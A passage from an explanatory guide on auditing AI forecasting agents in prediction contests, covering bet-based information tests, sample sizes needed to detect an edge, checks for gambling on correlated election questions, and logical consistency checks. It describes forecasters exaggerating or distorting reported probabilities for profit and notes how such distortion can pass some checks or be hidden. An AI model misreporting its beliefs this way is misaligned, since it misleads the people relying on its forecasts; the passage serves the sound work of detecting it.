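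When forecasters place their own bets, an auditor can run another test. Yamin and colleagues reason that if a report contains everything a model knows about an outcome, the model's actions shouldn't help predict it once the report is known. On medical diagnosis tasks, models' decisions did contain extra information, though not much for the strongest models. In a forecasting contest, the auditor would predict outcomes from the report and the market price, then check whether adding the bet improves the predictions. This would expose a risk-averse trader that reports the market price whatever it believes. It would miss uniform exaggeration, because if a report of 0.70 at a given price always means a belief of 0.60, the bet adds no information.

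#### How many outcomes it takes to find an edge

An auditor may also want to check whether a forecaster is more accurate than the market, and Foresight Arena keeps the records needed to do this. Each agent posts a cryptographic fingerprint, computed from its forecasts and a secret number, on a public blockchain. After the deadline, the agent reveals the forecasts and the number, and a program checks that they match the fingerprint. Agents can't copy rivals' sealed forecasts or revise their own, and anyone can recalculate the scores.

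Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many resolved predictions are needed to detect an edge, meaning here the agent's average score gap. The variance of the score gap on one question is 4q(1 − q)(r − m)², where q is the true probability. They assume independent events with probabilities near 50%, reports that differ from the price by 0.15, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real edge. The number required is then

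0.139/edge².

Confirming an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 predictions, or 50 rounds of seven markets, and confirming an edge of 0.01 takes four times as many. By the same formula, GPT-5's lead of 0.003 over the market in Prophet Arena's data would take about 15,000 predictions to confirm. If questions depend on a common event, even more predictions would be needed. Even 0.02 is a large edge, because an agent that differs from the price by 0.15 and has exactly the right probability gains only 0.0225 per question.

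The leaderboard in the Foresight Arena paper comes from a simulation that uses the names of real models only as placeholders. No live results appear to have been published since. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that a later version could score only the markets where an agent clearly disagrees with the price. As a payment rule, this would reward forecasters for exaggerating their disagreement to pass the cutoff. An auditor can safely analyse those markets separately if nobody's payment depends on the results.

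### Step 5: Look for one-sided errors on related questions

A forecaster competing for first place may gamble on an election by answering related questions as if one candidate were certain to win. The auditor can look for this before the election. Suppose a model gives candidate A a 50% chance of winning, and gives a policy an 80% chance of being adopted if A wins and a 20% chance if A loses. Its honest forecast for the policy is 50%. If it reports close to 80% when competing for a prize, and its answers to dozens of other questions also shift toward what it would forecast if A won, it is probably gambling on A.

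The model might instead be biased and actually expect A to win. To rule this out, the auditor asks for the candidate's chances and the policy forecasts while rewarding the model by the score alone. A biased model will still favour A.

Errors measured after the election are much weaker evidence. If A wins, about 80% of such policies will happen, and an honest forecaster who said 50% will have been too low on most of them. The auditor therefore needs the separate test periods described earlier and should treat all questions that depend on one election as a single group when calculating margins of error.

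### Step 6: Run logical consistency checks

A forecaster's probabilities can be logically inconsistent with each other, regardless of how events turn out. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests ten consistency rules by asking a model related questions separately.

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability |
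| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
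| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) |

The size of a violation is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities through a logarithmic market maker. A model fails a check if this profit is at least 0.01, roughly what a trader could make if the model gave an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. Across models, failures of the conditional check correlated with worse Brier scores, while results for the negation check were mixed.

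Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that a newer model, a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search for news, still broke these rules. They trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning on related questions and reconcile the answers, which cut the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and the squared error by 9.3%. Nothing in this setup rewarded dishonesty, so inconsistency alone isn't evidence of it.

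Andrews and Sarkar replace the separate rules with a single calculation of the largest profit a trader could guarantee across a set of related questions. Among 15 models, that profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in a set together, its inconsistency almost disappeared, so an auditor should ask each question in a separate session. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding that training on forecasting outcomes also reduced inconsistency, even though the training didn't target it. Two training runs may therefore differ in consistency only because one learned more.

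Reports can be consistent without being honest. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. A more serious problem for an auditor is that exaggeration under the proportional stake can also pass many of the checks. If the price is 0.50, the belief is 0.60 and λ is 1, the forecaster reports 0.70 for the event and 0.30 for its opposite, which add up to 1 and so pass the negation check.

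The checks can still help identify the kind of distortion. Suppose a forecaster believes that three candidates have chances of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. If overconfidence increases each report's distance from 50% by half, the forecaster reports 0.65, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.75. If overconfidence instead increases each report's distance from the market price by the same proportion, and the market prices add up to 1, the reports also add up to 1 unless one of them reaches a limit.

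The paraphrase check can test incentives directly if the organiser bets on only one of two equivalent questions, chosen at random, and tells the forecaster which. An honest forecaster gives both the same probability. At λ = 1, a forecaster exaggerating for profit would report 0.70 on the question with the bet and 0.60 on the other. Ordinary inconsistency would also produce differences, but over many pairs they shouldn't depend on which question has the bet. A developer could hide the difference by reconciling its bot's answers before submitting them, so the organiser should send the two questions at different times, with the same evidence and price.
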